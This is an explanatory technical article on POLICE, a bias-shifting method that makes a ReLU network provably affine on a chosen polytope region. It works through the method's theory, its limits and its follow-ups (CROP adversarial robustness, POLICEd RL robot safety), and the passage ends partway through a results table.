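# POLICE: Balestriero and LeCun's method for forcing a neural network to be affine in a chosen region

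## Before 2022: networks made of affine pieces, and why constraints were hard to guarantee

POLICE is a method for forcing a neural network to be exactly affine on a region of its input space that the user picks in advance. An affine function has the form Ax + b, a linear map plus a constant, so its graph is a straight line, a flat plane or the higher-dimensional equivalent. Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun, both then at Meta AI, introduced the method in *POLICE* (2022) and published it the next year at ICASSP, a signal-processing conference. The name stands for "Provably Optimal Linear Constraint Enforcement". The method works by shifting one kind of network parameter, the biases, and the geometry of an ordinary network explains why.

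### Layers, units and bends

A neural network computes its output in layers, each made up of units. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, sums the products and adds another number, its bias. It then applies an activation function to the result, u, which is called the pre-activation. The most common activation function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, u), which keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk, 2024) writes a layer's output as σ(Wz + b), where z is the layer's input, W is the matrix of weights, b is the vector of biases and σ is the activation function. Training adjusts W and b in small steps until the network's outputs are close to the data.

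Everything in a layer except the ReLU is affine, and a stack of affine maps is just another affine map. So whatever curvature a network has comes from the ReLUs. Two units are enough to see how:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)

Both units have weight 1. Their biases are 0 and −1.

| Input | Signs of the two pre-activations | f(x) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| x < 0 | −, − | 0 | 0 |
| 0 < x < 1 | +, − | x | 1 |
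| x > 1 | +, + | 2x − 1 | 2 |

The function f has three straight segments that join without a jump. At x = 1, for example, the formulas on both sides give 1. The function bends only where a pre-activation crosses zero. Changing the second bias from −1 to −2, with the weights unchanged, moves the second bend from x = 1 to x = 2 and makes f affine on the whole interval from 0 to 2.

The same thing happens with many inputs and many units. Take a network with one layer of ReLUs, f(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, and consider only the inputs that share one activation pattern, meaning one list of pre-activation signs. For those inputs each ReLU either keeps its number or deletes it, always the same way, so a diagonal matrix D of ones and zeros can stand in for the ReLU step. Then

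f(x) = W₂D(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂DW₁)x + (W₂Db₁ + b₂),

which is affine. Deeper networks only add more factors of the same kind. In general, for every input x in a piece ω (a set of inputs with one activation pattern),

f(x) = A_ω x + b_ω.

The matrix A_ω and the vector b_ω change from piece to piece. Together the pieces tile the whole input space, and this tiling is called the network's spline partition.

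Each piece is a convex polytope, which is a flat-sided region (possibly unbounded) that contains the straight segment between any two of its points. A first-layer unit has pre-activation w·x + b, and the inputs where this equals zero form a hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) that divides the space in two. Fixing the unit's sign selects one side, so fixing the signs of all first-layer units selects an intersection of half-spaces, which is a convex polytope. Within that polytope, the second layer's input is affine in x, so each second-layer unit also divides it with a flat boundary, and the resulting parts are convex. The same argument applies to later layers. Across several first-layer pieces, a second-layer boundary looks like a hyperplane folded wherever it meets a first-layer one.

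A network can have a great many affine pieces. In *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014) proved that the largest possible number grows exponentially with the number of layers, but only polynomially with their width. The affine maps on these pieces can't be set independently, because neighbouring maps must agree along their shared boundary. Balestriero and colleagues describe the maps as "highly coupled" for this reason. Constraining the network in one region therefore also affects neighbouring regions.

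### The 2018 spline theory

The general theory that POLICE rests on came after the counting work, in Balestriero and Baraniuk's *Mad Max* (2018), an expanded version of a paper they gave at the machine-learning conference ICML that year. A spline is a function made of simple pieces. Approximation theorists had long used splines but had trouble fitting them, because they had to choose both the pieces and the places where they meet. Balestriero and Baraniuk used max-affine splines, which take the largest of several affine functions at each input. ReLU, the larger of 0 and u, is the simplest example. The pieces of a max-affine spline meet where one affine function overtakes another, so the functions' slopes and offsets determine these places and nobody has to choose them separately.

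Their central theorem covers networks built from fully connected or convolutional layers, pooling, and convex, piecewise affine activation functions: ReLU, leaky ReLU (which shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero) and the absolute value. Each layer of such a network is exactly a set of max-affine splines, and the whole network is exactly an affine spline. For smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, the theorem gives only an approximation, and POLICE has the same limitation. Balestriero and Baraniuk acknowledge that earlier work had connected networks with splines, but mostly for particular architectures or to bound particular properties. In a 2019 follow-up, *The Geometry of Deep Networks*, Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues worked out how each unit and layer contributes to the partition of the input space.

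### The problem POLICE addresses

Suppose an engineer wants a network to learn the force in a spring from measurements. For small extensions the force follows Hooke's law, which is linear. Beyond that it does something complicated that only the data can tell. The network should fit all the data and be exactly affine on the region where the law holds. In the form that Balestriero and LeCun give the problem, one minimises

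‖f_θ − f*‖ + λ𝓡(θ), subject to f_θ being affine on R.

Here θ stands for all the weights and biases, f* for the target function (known only through training data), λ𝓡(θ) for an optional term that keeps the parameters small, and R for the constrained region.

They arrive at this from two more specific goals. In the first, the user wants the network's Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives that generalizes slope to many dimensions, to equal a given matrix A at every point of R. In the second, the user knows the full law on R, as with the spring, and wants f_θ(x) = A\*x + b\* there. Both goals require the network to be affine on R. An affine function has the same Jacobian everywhere, so once the network is affine on R, its Jacobian needs to be compared with A at only one point. Balestriero and LeCun propose adding the mismatch at that point to the training objective. How closely the Jacobian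 then matches A depends on how well training goes, but the network is supposed to be affine on R regardless.

Balestriero and LeCun devote one sentence to the uses of constraints, naming physical properties that a model should obey and robustness to noise, including adversarial noise (small changes to an input chosen to cause an error). For the physical properties, they cite three textbooks on partial differential equations. The paper makes no claim about AI alignment.

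If x and x + δ both lie in an affine region, the output changes by exactly Aδ, so a bound on A limits how much the output can change. A can still be large in an affine region, but there is some evidence that large affine regions and robustness go together in ordinary training. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) use the spline partition to study a handful of internal values that grow far larger than the rest, and argue that these values push data points away from the bends. When they set the four largest such values to zero in a small language model, a count of the bends near data points rose from about 12 to 43, and the share of predictions that an attack left unchanged fell from 59% to 2%. Zeroing four random values had almost no effect. But zeroing the largest values also reduced accuracy without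 any attack from 63% to 26%, so it is hard to say how much of the drop in robustness the bends explain.

### Penalties and patches

The usual way to train a network to follow a rule is to add a penalty to the training objective that grows as the network violates the rule. This is a soft constraint, because training encourages the network to follow the rule but doesn't guarantee that it will. A hard constraint holds at every point it covers, regardless of how training turns out.

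A penalty needs points at which to measure violations, and it is silent about everything between them. Three ReLUs are enough to exploit the gap. The function

ReLU(x − 0.52) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.55) + ReLU(x − 0.58)

is zero everywhere except for a small triangular bump between 0.52 and 0.58. Add it to an affine function, check the sum at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, and both its values and its slopes look perfectly affine.

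This also happens in practice. In *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*, Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon (2026) trained networks on noisy data with a penalty for decreasing output, measured on a grid of 200 points. In one run with a network of sine-wave units, the penalty fell to zero on the grid while violations persisted between the points. They also found that a penalty has no effect once the rule is satisfied, so fitting the data can make the network violate it again. With a more conventional network, only 2 of 100 penalty-trained runs had no violations when checked at 10,000 points. They tested monotonicity and convexity rather than affinity, but a finite grid can miss violations between its points whatever the constraint.

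More points help when there are one or two inputs. But a grid with 10 points per axis has 10^D points for D inputs, which is a hundred for two inputs, a million for six, and 10^784 for a 28-by-28-pixel image. Balestriero and LeCun reject the penalty method for this reason. Wiedemann and colleagues found that when they used the penalty method to enforce convexity, its worst violation grew about tenfold between two inputs and three, even with 10,000 fresh points at every training step. Their own method, which also encourages convexity without guaranteeing it, did better but still failed in every run with four or five inputs. They recommend building the constraint into the architecture when there is a known way to do so.

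A cruder approach avoids the training problem by using a fixed formula Ax + b inside R and the network outside. The result is affine on R, but it generally jumps at the boundary. For example, suppose the formula x replaces the two-unit network above on the interval from 0.5 to 1.5. The two agree at 0.5, but at 1.5 the formula gives 1.5 and the network gives 2, so the output jumps by 0.5. With one input and a free choice of slope, one could avoid the jump by drawing a line through the network's values at both endpoints. This fails if the user has prescribed a different slope. It also rarely works with two or more inputs, because the boundary of R is then a curve or surface, and the network's values along it are unlikely to lie on one plane.

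### Checking a finished network

By 2022 there was a substantial literature on proving properties of neural networks, most of it about verification, in which a property is proved or refuted after the network has been trained. In *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) define the task as showing that every input in a set 𝒳 leads to an output in a set 𝒴. A verifier returns "holds", "fails" (often with a counterexample) or "unknown". It is sound if the property is true whenever it returns "holds". A sound verifier can therefore guarantee a property over infinitely many inputs, which testing cannot do.

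Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every instance. The obvious approach splits each ReLU into its two cases, but n ReLUs can produce 2ⁿ combinations. Their solver avoids most of the splitting, and they used it to prove properties of 45 prototype collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft, for example that a network always reports no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away. Each network had 300 ReLUs, so trying every combination would have meant checking about 10^90 cases.

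Verifiers have improved greatly since then, but some checks still take too long. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report a test of the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, on six image classifiers already trained for provable robustness. Of 60,000 checks, 2,994 were still unfinished after 1,000 seconds each. For the worst of the six networks, 14% were unfinished.

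Verification can establish that an output is acceptable, for example that an image keeps its label, which being affine on a region does not guarantee. But verification does not change the network, so if the check fails, the engineer has to retrain the network and verify it again.

### A constraint inside the architecture

Some researchers had already built hard constraints into the network. Frerix, Nießner and Cremers (2019), in *Homogeneous Linear Inequality Constraints for Neural Network Activations*, handle rules of the form Az ≤ 0, where z is the output of a layer, usually the last. The vectors that satisfy such a rule form a cone with its tip at zero, and every point in the cone is a combination of finitely many fixed directions, called rays, with non-negative coefficients. Their algorithm computes the rays before training, so the network learns only the coefficients. Taking the absolute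 values of the coefficients keeps them non-negative, so the output satisfies the rule whatever the network's weights are.

They tested it on a network that generates handwritten digits, requiring the image's 16 tiles to alternate between lighter and darker on average, like a checkerboard. They compared this with training the network without the constraint and then moving each output to the nearest permitted image. Producing 59,000 samples that way took 40 seconds, compared with 0.75 seconds with the built-in constraint. The method's weakness is the preparation, because the number of rays can grow very rapidly as inequalities and dimensions increase. Accuracy can suffer too. In a simpler test where the best possible answer was known, the constrained network's error was within 9% of the optimum, while correcting outputs after unconstrained training brought the error within 1%.

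Balestriero and LeCun do not cite this work, and they present POLICE as "the first provable affine constraint enforcement method" for deep networks. That claim has to be read narrowly, because Frerix and colleagues had a method for provably enforcing linear constraints three years earlier. Their constraints restrict which outputs are possible for every input, but do not control how the output varies within a chosen input region. A network's output z can satisfy Az ≤ 0 everywhere without being an affine function of the input in that region.

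## 2022 to 2023: how POLICE works and what it proves

POLICE shifts a network's biases until no pre-activation crosses zero inside the chosen region R, so the network has no bends there. Balestriero and LeCun assume that R is a convex polytope, or close to one, and that the user can list its vertices (corner points) v₁, …, v_P. R is then the convex hull of the vertices, the set of all their weighted averages.

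### The algorithm

Training runs the data through the network in batches. Under POLICE, the vertices go through the network together with every batch, and each layer does the following:

1. Compute every unit's pre-activation at every vertex, using the current weights and biases.
2. For each unit, take a majority vote of the signs. If at least half of the vertices give a positive number, the unit's side s is +1. Otherwise it is −1.
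3. Find the vertex that is furthest on the wrong side of zero, and shift the unit's bias just enough to bring that vertex to zero. If no vertex is on the wrong side, leave the bias alone.
4. Apply the shifted layer to the data and the vertices, and pass both on to the next layer.

In symbols, if H_p is a unit's pre-activation at vertex p, the shift is

c = s · max_p max(0, −sH_p).

After the shift, s(H_p + c) ≥ 0 for every vertex, because the shift is as large as the largest violation. This is the condition in Balestriero and LeCun's Proposition 1, and the shift satisfies it for any weights. An output layer with no activation function is already affine, so it needs no shift.

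### A triangle and two units

Take the triangle with vertices (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), and a network with two units:

h₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5

h₂ = x₁ − x₂ − 0.25

output = 2 ReLU(h₁) + 3 ReLU(h₂) + 1

| Vertex | h₁ before | h₂ before | h₁ after | h₂ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0 | −1 |
| (1,0) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 0.5 | −1.25 | 1 | −2 |

h₁ is positive at two of the three vertices and −0.5 at (0,0), so POLICE raises its bias by 0.5 to match the majority sign. h₂ is negative at two vertices and 0.75 at (1,0), so POLICE lowers its bias by 0.75. On the triangle, ReLU now leaves h₁ = x₁ + x₂ unchanged and sets h₂ to zero, so the output is 2(x₁ + x₂) + 1.

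| Point | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0.5,0) | 1.75 | 2 |
| (1,0) | 4.25 | 3 |

An affine function's value at the midpoint of a segment is the average of its values at the two ends. Before the shifts, that average was 2.625, but the actual midpoint value was 1.75. After the shifts, both are 2.

The shifts also change the function outside the triangle. For example, the output at (2,0) falls from 9.25 to 8. Some change outside the triangle is needed to keep the function continuous. The result is still an ordinary ReLU network, so it has no jump at the edge of R, unlike the patched formula in the previous section. The network can also be affine beyond the region the user chose. Here it is affine on the whole unbounded wedge where x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1.

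The second unit now outputs zero on the triangle, so training points there can no longer affect its weights, although points with x₁ − x₂ > 1 still can. If every unit in some layer ended up on the negative side, the network would be constant on R, which is affine but rarely useful. Leaky ReLU avoids this problem, and Balestriero and LeCun use it in their classification and regression examples.

### Why gradients still flow

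Suppose a unit has weights w and bias b, and v* is the vertex with the worst violation. The shift is then −(w·v* + b), so the new pre-activation at any input x is

w·x + b − (w·v* + b) = w·(x − v*).

In the triangle, this gives h₁ = x₁ + x₂ (with v* at the origin) and h₂ = (x₁ − 1) − x₂ (with v* at (1,0)). The expression is differentiable in the weights. In deeper layers, v* is the output of the earlier layers at that vertex, so gradients also reach the earlier weights through v*. The old bias b cancels, so it receives no gradient while the unit needs a shift.

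Gradient descent therefore trains the constrained network. Training without the constraint and applying the shifts once at the end would also make the network affine on R, but the fit to the data could become much worse, with no further training to correct it. In the triangle example, the shifts alone change the output at (1,0) from 4.25 to 3.

A small change in the weights usually leaves the vote unchanged, so the vote adds nothing to the gradient, but sometimes a small change flips it. If a unit's pre-activations at three vertices are 1, 0.01 and −1, the vote is positive and the shift is +1. If a training step lowers the middle number to −0.01, the vote turns negative and the shift becomes −1, so the unit's pre-activation drops by about 2 everywhere. *mPOLICE* (Ataei, Cheong and Butscher, 2025), which extends the method to several regions, warns that majority voting can be unstable when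 the split is nearly even. Balestriero and LeCun don't discuss the problem, and their examples trained successfully.

After training, the weights and vertices are fixed, so the shifts are too. The user runs the vertices through the network one last time, adds each shift to the corresponding bias and discards the vertices. The resulting network has the same size and speed as the original. In *POLICEd RL*, Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr (2024) did this with their robot controllers, making a copy of each trained network with the shifts added to its biases.

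### Why it is enough to check the vertices

Every point x in R is a weighted average of the vertices, x = α₁v₁ + … + α_P v_P, where the α's are non-negative and sum to one. For any affine function h,

h(x) = α₁h(v₁) + … + α_P h(v_P).

After its shift, a first-layer unit has an affine pre-activation that is either at least zero at every vertex or at most zero at every vertex. Its value at any point in R is a weighted average of its values at the vertices, so it stays on the same side of zero throughout R. ReLU then either leaves it unchanged on all of R or sets it to zero on all of R, so the unit's output is affine in x on R.

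The second layer's pre-activations are affine functions of the first layer's outputs, so they are affine functions of x on R too. The averaging formula therefore applies to them, and the second layer is affine on R by the same argument. The same reasoning applies to each later layer, so the whole network is affine on R.

By this argument, step 4 has to pass the vertices through the shifted layer. In the triangle, the unshifted ReLU(h₁) is 0 at the origin, 0.5 at (1,0) and 0 halfway between them, where an affine function with those endpoint values would be 0.25. If the second layer were adjusted using only the values at the vertices, the adjustment would not account for this dip.

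Ataei and colleagues prove it in essentially this way. Balestriero and LeCun's proof is shorter. Vertices with the same signs lie in the same piece of the spline partition, and pieces are convex, so that piece contains all of R. Their proof has a small gap, because a shift puts a vertex exactly on zero, at the border between two pieces. The layer-by-layer proof closes this gap by allowing zeros, but it assumes exact arithmetic. On a computer, rounding could leave a vertex slightly on the wrong side, though the optional margin in Ataei and colleagues' condition could absorb such errors.

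The proof does not depend on how well the network has learned, so the guarantee holds at every training step.

### "Necessary and sufficient"

Balestriero and LeCun's Theorem 1 says that matching signs at the vertices, in every layer, are "necessary and sufficient" for the network to be affine on R. Their proof covers only sufficiency, and necessity is false. A one-line counterexample is

ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x.

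This is affine everywhere, yet both pre-activations change sign at zero.

In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) distinguish activation regions, where the signs are constant, from linear regions, where the function has no bend. They note that other work often conflates the two. They also prove that, for typical weights, most activation regions have different slopes, so exact cancellations like the one above are rare.

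But necessity also fails in a way that isn't rare. In ReLU(ReLU(x) − 5), with x between −1 and 1, the inner unit's pre-activation changes sign at zero, but the outer unit's is negative throughout, so the output is always zero. Small changes to the weights and biases don't affect this. Hanin and Rolnick mention the same case, in which ReLUs zero out an entire layer and many activation regions merge into one linear region.

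The guarantee still holds because it needs the condition only to be sufficient. But POLICE sometimes changes a network that is already affine. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x on the interval from −1 to 1. Both votes are tied, and ties count as positive, so POLICE raises both biases by 1. The output becomes (x + 1) − (1 − x) = 2x, which is still affine, but training has to undo the doubling of the slope.

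### "Optimal"

The O in POLICE stands for "optimal", and Balestriero and LeCun call their solution "provably optimal". They don't say what it optimises, and no theorem in the paper addresses optimality. The solution is optimal in one narrow sense, which is that once the vote has chosen a side for a unit, the shift is the smallest change to its bias that puts every vertex on that side.

The majority vote can lead to a larger shift than necessary. Suppose a unit's pre-activations at three vertices are 0.1, 0.1 and −10. The vote is two to one for positive, so the bias goes up by 10, although the negative side would have needed a shift of only 0.1. Balestriero and LeCun call the majority vote "arbitrary" and suggest margins as a possible alternative. Ataei and colleagues suggest using the average pre-activation. Here the average is about −3.3, which gives the smaller shift, but it won't always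 do so. Comparing the largest positive value with the absolute value of the most negative one always finds the smaller shift.

Even that might not give the best network. In this example, the smaller shift makes the unit inactive on R while the larger one keeps it active, and which is better depends on the data. Shifts in early layers also change the inputs to later layers, so minimising each shift doesn't necessarily minimise the total. The word "Optimal" in the method's full name is therefore best not taken literally.

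### Guaranteed shape, trained content

POLICE proves that the network equals Ax + b on R for some A and b, but it doesn't determine their values. Bouvier (2024) makes the same point in *An Overview of "POLICEd RL"*, writing that the algorithm enforces the affine structure but not the specific values of the matrix and the offset. In the triangle, the network's weights determined the slope of 2 in each direction and the offset of 1. If the user had wanted x₁ + x₂, the guarantee would still have held, but the network's output would have been wrong.

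To give the network a target slope A in the region, Balestriero and LeCun add a term that measures the mismatch at one point. One point is enough to detect any violation because the network is affine throughout the region. They call this a "barrier method", but in practice it works as a penalty, because training still has to bring the term down to zero and usually will only get close.

Ataei and colleagues trained a network to approximate sin(x) while making it constant at sin(π/3) on one interval and at most −0.5 on another. After 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) without the constraints, they enforced affine behaviour on both intervals and gradually increased a penalty on values that broke the constraints. Their measure of violation fell from 0.026 to 0.0008, so the constraints were nearly but not exactly met. The network's error on the rest of the curve rose from 0.0044 to 0.0072.

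Although Balestriero and LeCun don't propose it, a user who knows the full law A\*x + b\* could also make the network match it exactly on R. The network's current A and b on R are easy to compute, so the user could add (A\* − A)x + (b\* − b) to its output everywhere. The sum equals A\*x + b\* on R and remains continuous. In the triangle, adding −(x₁ + x₂) − 1 would give exactly x₁ + x₂. The extra term also changes the output outside R, so the user would want to include it during training to let the network adapt.

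Training determines which affine function the network computes on R, but the guarantee that it is affine is still useful because it makes the function easy to check. An affine function reaches its largest and smallest values on R at the vertices, so evaluating the network at the P vertices is enough to confirm that an output never exceeds a limit anywhere in R.

### What the experiments show

Balestriero and LeCun's demonstrations all use networks with two inputs. In the classification example, a network with three layers of width 256 learns to separate orange points from purple ones, and its decision boundary is straight inside the constrained region and curved elsewhere. In the regression examples, a four-layer network learns a surface over the plane. The constrained regions in these examples include a triangle, a polygon and a near-circle, according to the documentation for their code.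 Snapshots after 5, 50 and 10,000 training steps show the fit improving while the surface stays flat over the region.

These pictures show that the algorithm works as described and that gradient descent can train a network under the constraint. They give little indication of how much the constraint reduces accuracy. Balestriero and LeCun write that the network approximates the target "very accurately", but they give no error figures, no comparison with an unconstrained network and no accuracy on any standard dataset.

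Balestriero and LeCun measured speed on larger networks by timing one forward and backward pass on a batch of 1,024 points, averaged over 1,024 runs. The constrained region was a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle to more dimensions.

| Inputs | Layers | Width | Unconstrained (ms) | POLICE (ms) | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 256 | 0.9 | 4.3 | 4.5× |
| 2 | 4 | 64 | 1.3 | 7.7 | 5.7× |
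| 2 | 4 | 4,096 | 27.9 | 40.3 | 1.4× |
| 784 | 2 | 1,024 | 0.9 | 5.2 | 5.5× |
| 784 | 8 | 1,024 | 3.1 | 20.4 | 6.6× |
| 3,072 | 6 | 4,096 | 51.9 | 202.2 | 3.9× |

The slowdown seems to have two causes. A simplex in 3,072 dimensions has 3,073 vertices, so the network in the last row processes 4,097 points per batch instead of 1,024, a fourfold increase that matches the slowdown of 3.9. With two inputs there are only three extra points, so most of the slowdown must come from the additional steps in each layer. Those steps matter less when the layer itself takes longer to compute, as in the third row. Balestriero and LeCun call their implementation naive and expect a better one to be much faster. The slowdown can also be worse than any in the table. The documentation for their code lists a factor of 10.2 for a network with 16 layers and two inputs.

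### How many vertices?

Balestriero and LeCun give the method's computational complexity as O(KP), where K is the complexity of running the network on one point and P is the number of vertices of the region. They conclude that the method will "often be unimpaired by the curse of dimensionality", because a simplex in D dimensions has only D + 1 vertices.

That is correct for a simplex, but few applications call for one. The natural region is often a box, in which each input can vary independently between two limits. If each pixel of an image may change by a small amount, for example, the possible images form a box. A box in D dimensions has 2^D vertices, which is 4 for two inputs but about 10^236 for 784 pixels, too many for the algorithm to list. So POLICE avoids the exponential number of sample points that a penalty needs, but for a box it needs an exponential number of vertices. Bouvier,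 Nagpal and Mehr name this among the limitations of their method, which uses POLICE on box-like regions.

Other shapes require much less computation because they have fewer vertices. If the limit applies to the sum of all the pixel changes rather than to each one, the region has only 2D vertices, or 1,568 for the same image. A simplex enclosing the box would have 785 vertices, but if it shares a corner with the box, it must reach 784 times as far along each axis as the box does, and the network would have to be affine on all of that extra space.

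The exponential cost comes from listing the vertices, though, and the problem doesn't strictly require the list. By the time the algorithm reaches a given layer, all the earlier layers are already affine on R, so each unit's pre-activation there has the form a·x + c. On a box with centre m and half-width r in every direction, its smallest and largest values are

a·m + c ± r(|a₁| + … + |a_D|).

These two numbers are enough to compute the shift. The sign of the value at the centre can replace the vote, because that value equals the average over all the vertices, which Ataei and colleagues use instead. Computing a and c for every unit takes about as much work as passing D + 1 points through the network, the same as for a simplex. The published algorithm doesn't do this, so users can't run it on a high-dimensional box.

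## 2023 to 2024: first uses, in adversarial robustness and robot control

The first two uses of POLICE were in classifiers that must withstand adversarial attacks and in robots that must stay out of unsafe states. Both uses need a further argument to show correctness or safety, because a network that is affine on a region can still give the wrong label or steer a robot into an unsafe state.

### CROP: pushing the decision boundary away

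A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs where its answer switches from one class to another. To change the label of an image, an attacker has to push it across that boundary, so a wide margin between the image and the boundary makes the attack harder. Networks tend to leave the narrowest margins around classes with few training examples. In *Provable Instance Specific Robustness via Linear Constraints* (2023), Humayun, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, including Balestriero, proposed using the bias shift to widen the margin around samples that the user picks. They call the method CROP, for "linear Constraints for Provable RObustness".

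The user surrounds a sample x with points slightly more than a distance ε away, which serve as the vertices of a polytope. For a two-class classifier with a single output whose sign gives the class, CROP computes the output at every vertex and shifts the output unit's bias until all the signs agree. According to the theorem, if the polytope contains x, all its vertices are more than ε from x, and the output has the same sign at all of them, then the decision boundary is at least ε from x. The user can constrain earlier layers too, but the theorem doesn't require it.

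Humayun and colleagues first tried this on two-dimensional data in which one class had a twentieth as many samples as the other. Exact plots of the decision boundary show that it moves away from the rare class when the constraint is applied.

Their main test used MNIST, a dataset of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits. They trained a small network until it made no errors on the training images, found that 9 was the easiest digit to attack, and fine-tuned the network for five epochs to protect the 9s. For CROP, they placed 50 vertices at distance 1 from each training image of a 9. They compared CROP with adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 8/255.

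| Accuracy (%) | Before fine-tuning | CROP | Best adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All digits, no attack | 97.88 | 90.18 | 96.83 |
| 9s, no attack | 97.52 | 99.81 | 99.11 |
| 9s, PGD attack (100 steps) | 40.83 | 88.40 | 85.88 |
| 9s, AutoAttack | 28.34 | 86.81 | 82.95 |

PGD changes the image in repeated small steps that increase the network's error, and AutoAttack combines four different attacks. CROP gave the best protection for the 9s but made the network much less accurate on other digits. The MNIST test set has 10,000 images, of which 1,009 are 9s, so these figures imply that the error rate on the other nine digits rose from about 2% to about 11%. The network had probably become more likely to label any image a 9. A network that labelled every image a 9 would score 100% in the last three rows of the table. It would have been useful to compare CROP with adding a constant to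 the original network's score for 9, which also trades accuracy on other digits for robustness on this one. Humayun and colleagues acknowledge the lower overall accuracy but don't make this comparison.

### Is CROP's robustness provable?

CROP's theorem is false as stated, for two separate reasons.

One problem is that vertices at distance ε don't enclose a ball of radius ε. An equilateral triangle with vertices at distance 1 from its centre contains only a disc of radius 0.5. A straight decision boundary 0.6 from the centre can therefore miss the triangle, leaving all three vertices on the same side, even though the theorem implies that the boundary is almost 1 away. The problem gets worse with more dimensions, because the equivalent simplex in D dimensions contains only a ball of radius 1/D, which is about 0.0013 for an MNIST image.

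The other reason is that the network can bend inside the region. Take one input, the sample x = 0, vertices at −1 and 1, and the network

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 0.5.

Its output is 0.5 at both vertices, so the signs agree and CROP changes nothing. But the output at the sample is −0.5, and the decision boundary is only 0.5 away on either side. Humayun and colleagues say their condition follows directly from Balestriero and LeCun's theorem, which requires matching signs in every layer. Constraining every layer would fix this problem, but not the one with the triangle.

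The MNIST test doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires more vertices than dimensions, which means at least 785 for a 784-pixel MNIST image, but the test used 50. The convex hull of 50 points has at most 49 dimensions, so it has no volume in the 784-dimensional space, and almost any change to an image in the hull moves it outside. If the 50 directions were random, the hull almost certainly didn't contain the image. The theorem also covers only two classes. With MNIST's ten classes, the label is the digit with the highest score, which can change without any score changing sign.

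Even where the signs agree, poisoned training data could give the whole region the wrong label, because training determines which side of the boundary the region is on. Humayun and colleagues nevertheless claim that CROP protects against such data, because the constraint holds regardless of training. Their pseudocode, as printed, also moves the vertices to the side opposite the majority, contrary to their description. For example, outputs of 1, 1 and −10 all end up negative.

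Finally, they removed the constraint for the last two of the five epochs, so the network they tested finished training without it. The accuracies in the table measure how well that network withstood particular attacks, and a stronger attack might succeed more often.

It seems possible to guarantee robustness for a single image. The attacks can reach only a box around the image, and the centre-and-width formula in the previous section can be used to constrain every layer on that box without listing its vertices. Once the network is affine there, the same formula gives the smallest lead, anywhere in the box, of the correct class's score over each of the others. Protecting thousands of images separately would require a method that handles several regions.

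### POLICEd RL: a buffer in front of the danger

In reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high reward. The controller is called a policy, and here it is a neural network that takes the robot's state (such as its position and speed) and returns an action. The usual way to discourage dangerous behaviour is to subtract a penalty from the reward, which is a soft constraint. *POLICEd RL*, which Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr presented at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July 2024, uses POLICE to impose a hard constraint instead.

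The robot's motion follows ṡ = f(s, a), where s is the state, a is the action and ṡ is the rate at which the state changes. The function f is a black box, meaning the user can run the robot or a simulator but doesn't know the equations. The safety rule is a single inequality, Cs ≤ d. For example, if Cs is the height of the robot's hand, the hand must not rise above d.

The buffer is the set of states with Cs between d − r and d, so a robot that starts below the buffer has to cross it to break the rule. If Cs never increases inside the buffer, the robot can't get across. POLICE makes the policy affine on the buffer, so a = Ds + e there for some matrix D and vector e.

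If the robot's motion were also affine in s and a, the rate of change of Cs would be affine in s throughout the buffer, so checking the vertices would be enough. Robots are rarely that simple, so the method includes an allowance ε for how far the motion is from affine. It is any number for which some A, B and c satisfy

|Cf(s, a) − C(As + Ba + c)| ≤ ε

for every state in the buffer and every permitted action. The policy then has to meet the repulsion condition at every vertex v:

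Cf(v, μ(v)) ≤ −2ε,

where μ(v) is the action that the policy chooses at v. The proof goes from the vertices to the rest of the buffer in three steps:

1. At each vertex, the true rate is at most −2ε. The affine model is off by at most ε, so the model's rate there is at most −ε.
2. With an affine policy, the model's rate is affine in s, so by the averaging argument in the previous section it is at most −ε everywhere in the buffer.
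3. The true rate differs from the model's by at most ε, so it is at most zero everywhere in the buffer.

If ε is 0.1 metres per second, the hand must retreat from the limit at 0.2 metres per second or more at each vertex. Elsewhere in the buffer it may retreat more slowly or stand still, but it can't advance. The second step needs POLICE because, with an ordinary network, the hand could retreat at every vertex and still advance elsewhere in the buffer.

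A robot controlled in discrete time steps could also cross the whole buffer in one step. The buffer therefore has to be at least as deep as the farthest the robot can advance in a step, a distance Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr estimate from sampled movements.

They first tested the method on a simulated cart balancing a pole. When the pole leaned between 0.1 and 0.2 radians, it was not allowed to be tipping further over. They estimated ε at about 0.7, so the theorem requires an angular acceleration of −1.4 radians per second squared or lower at each vertex. Training alternated between earning reward and correcting violations at the vertices. The policy with POLICE met their repulsion condition at every vertex after 1,180 episodes (practice runs), while a policy trained the same way without POLICE never met it over the whole buffer.

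### The seven-joint arm

In the main experiment, a simulated arm with seven joints had to bring its hand to a target just below a box-shaped forbidden zone without entering the zone. Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr ran each trained policy for 500 episodes from random starting positions.

| Method | Reached target (%) | Reached target without violation (%) | Episodes without violation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
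| POLICEd RL | 93.4 | 93.4 | 100 |
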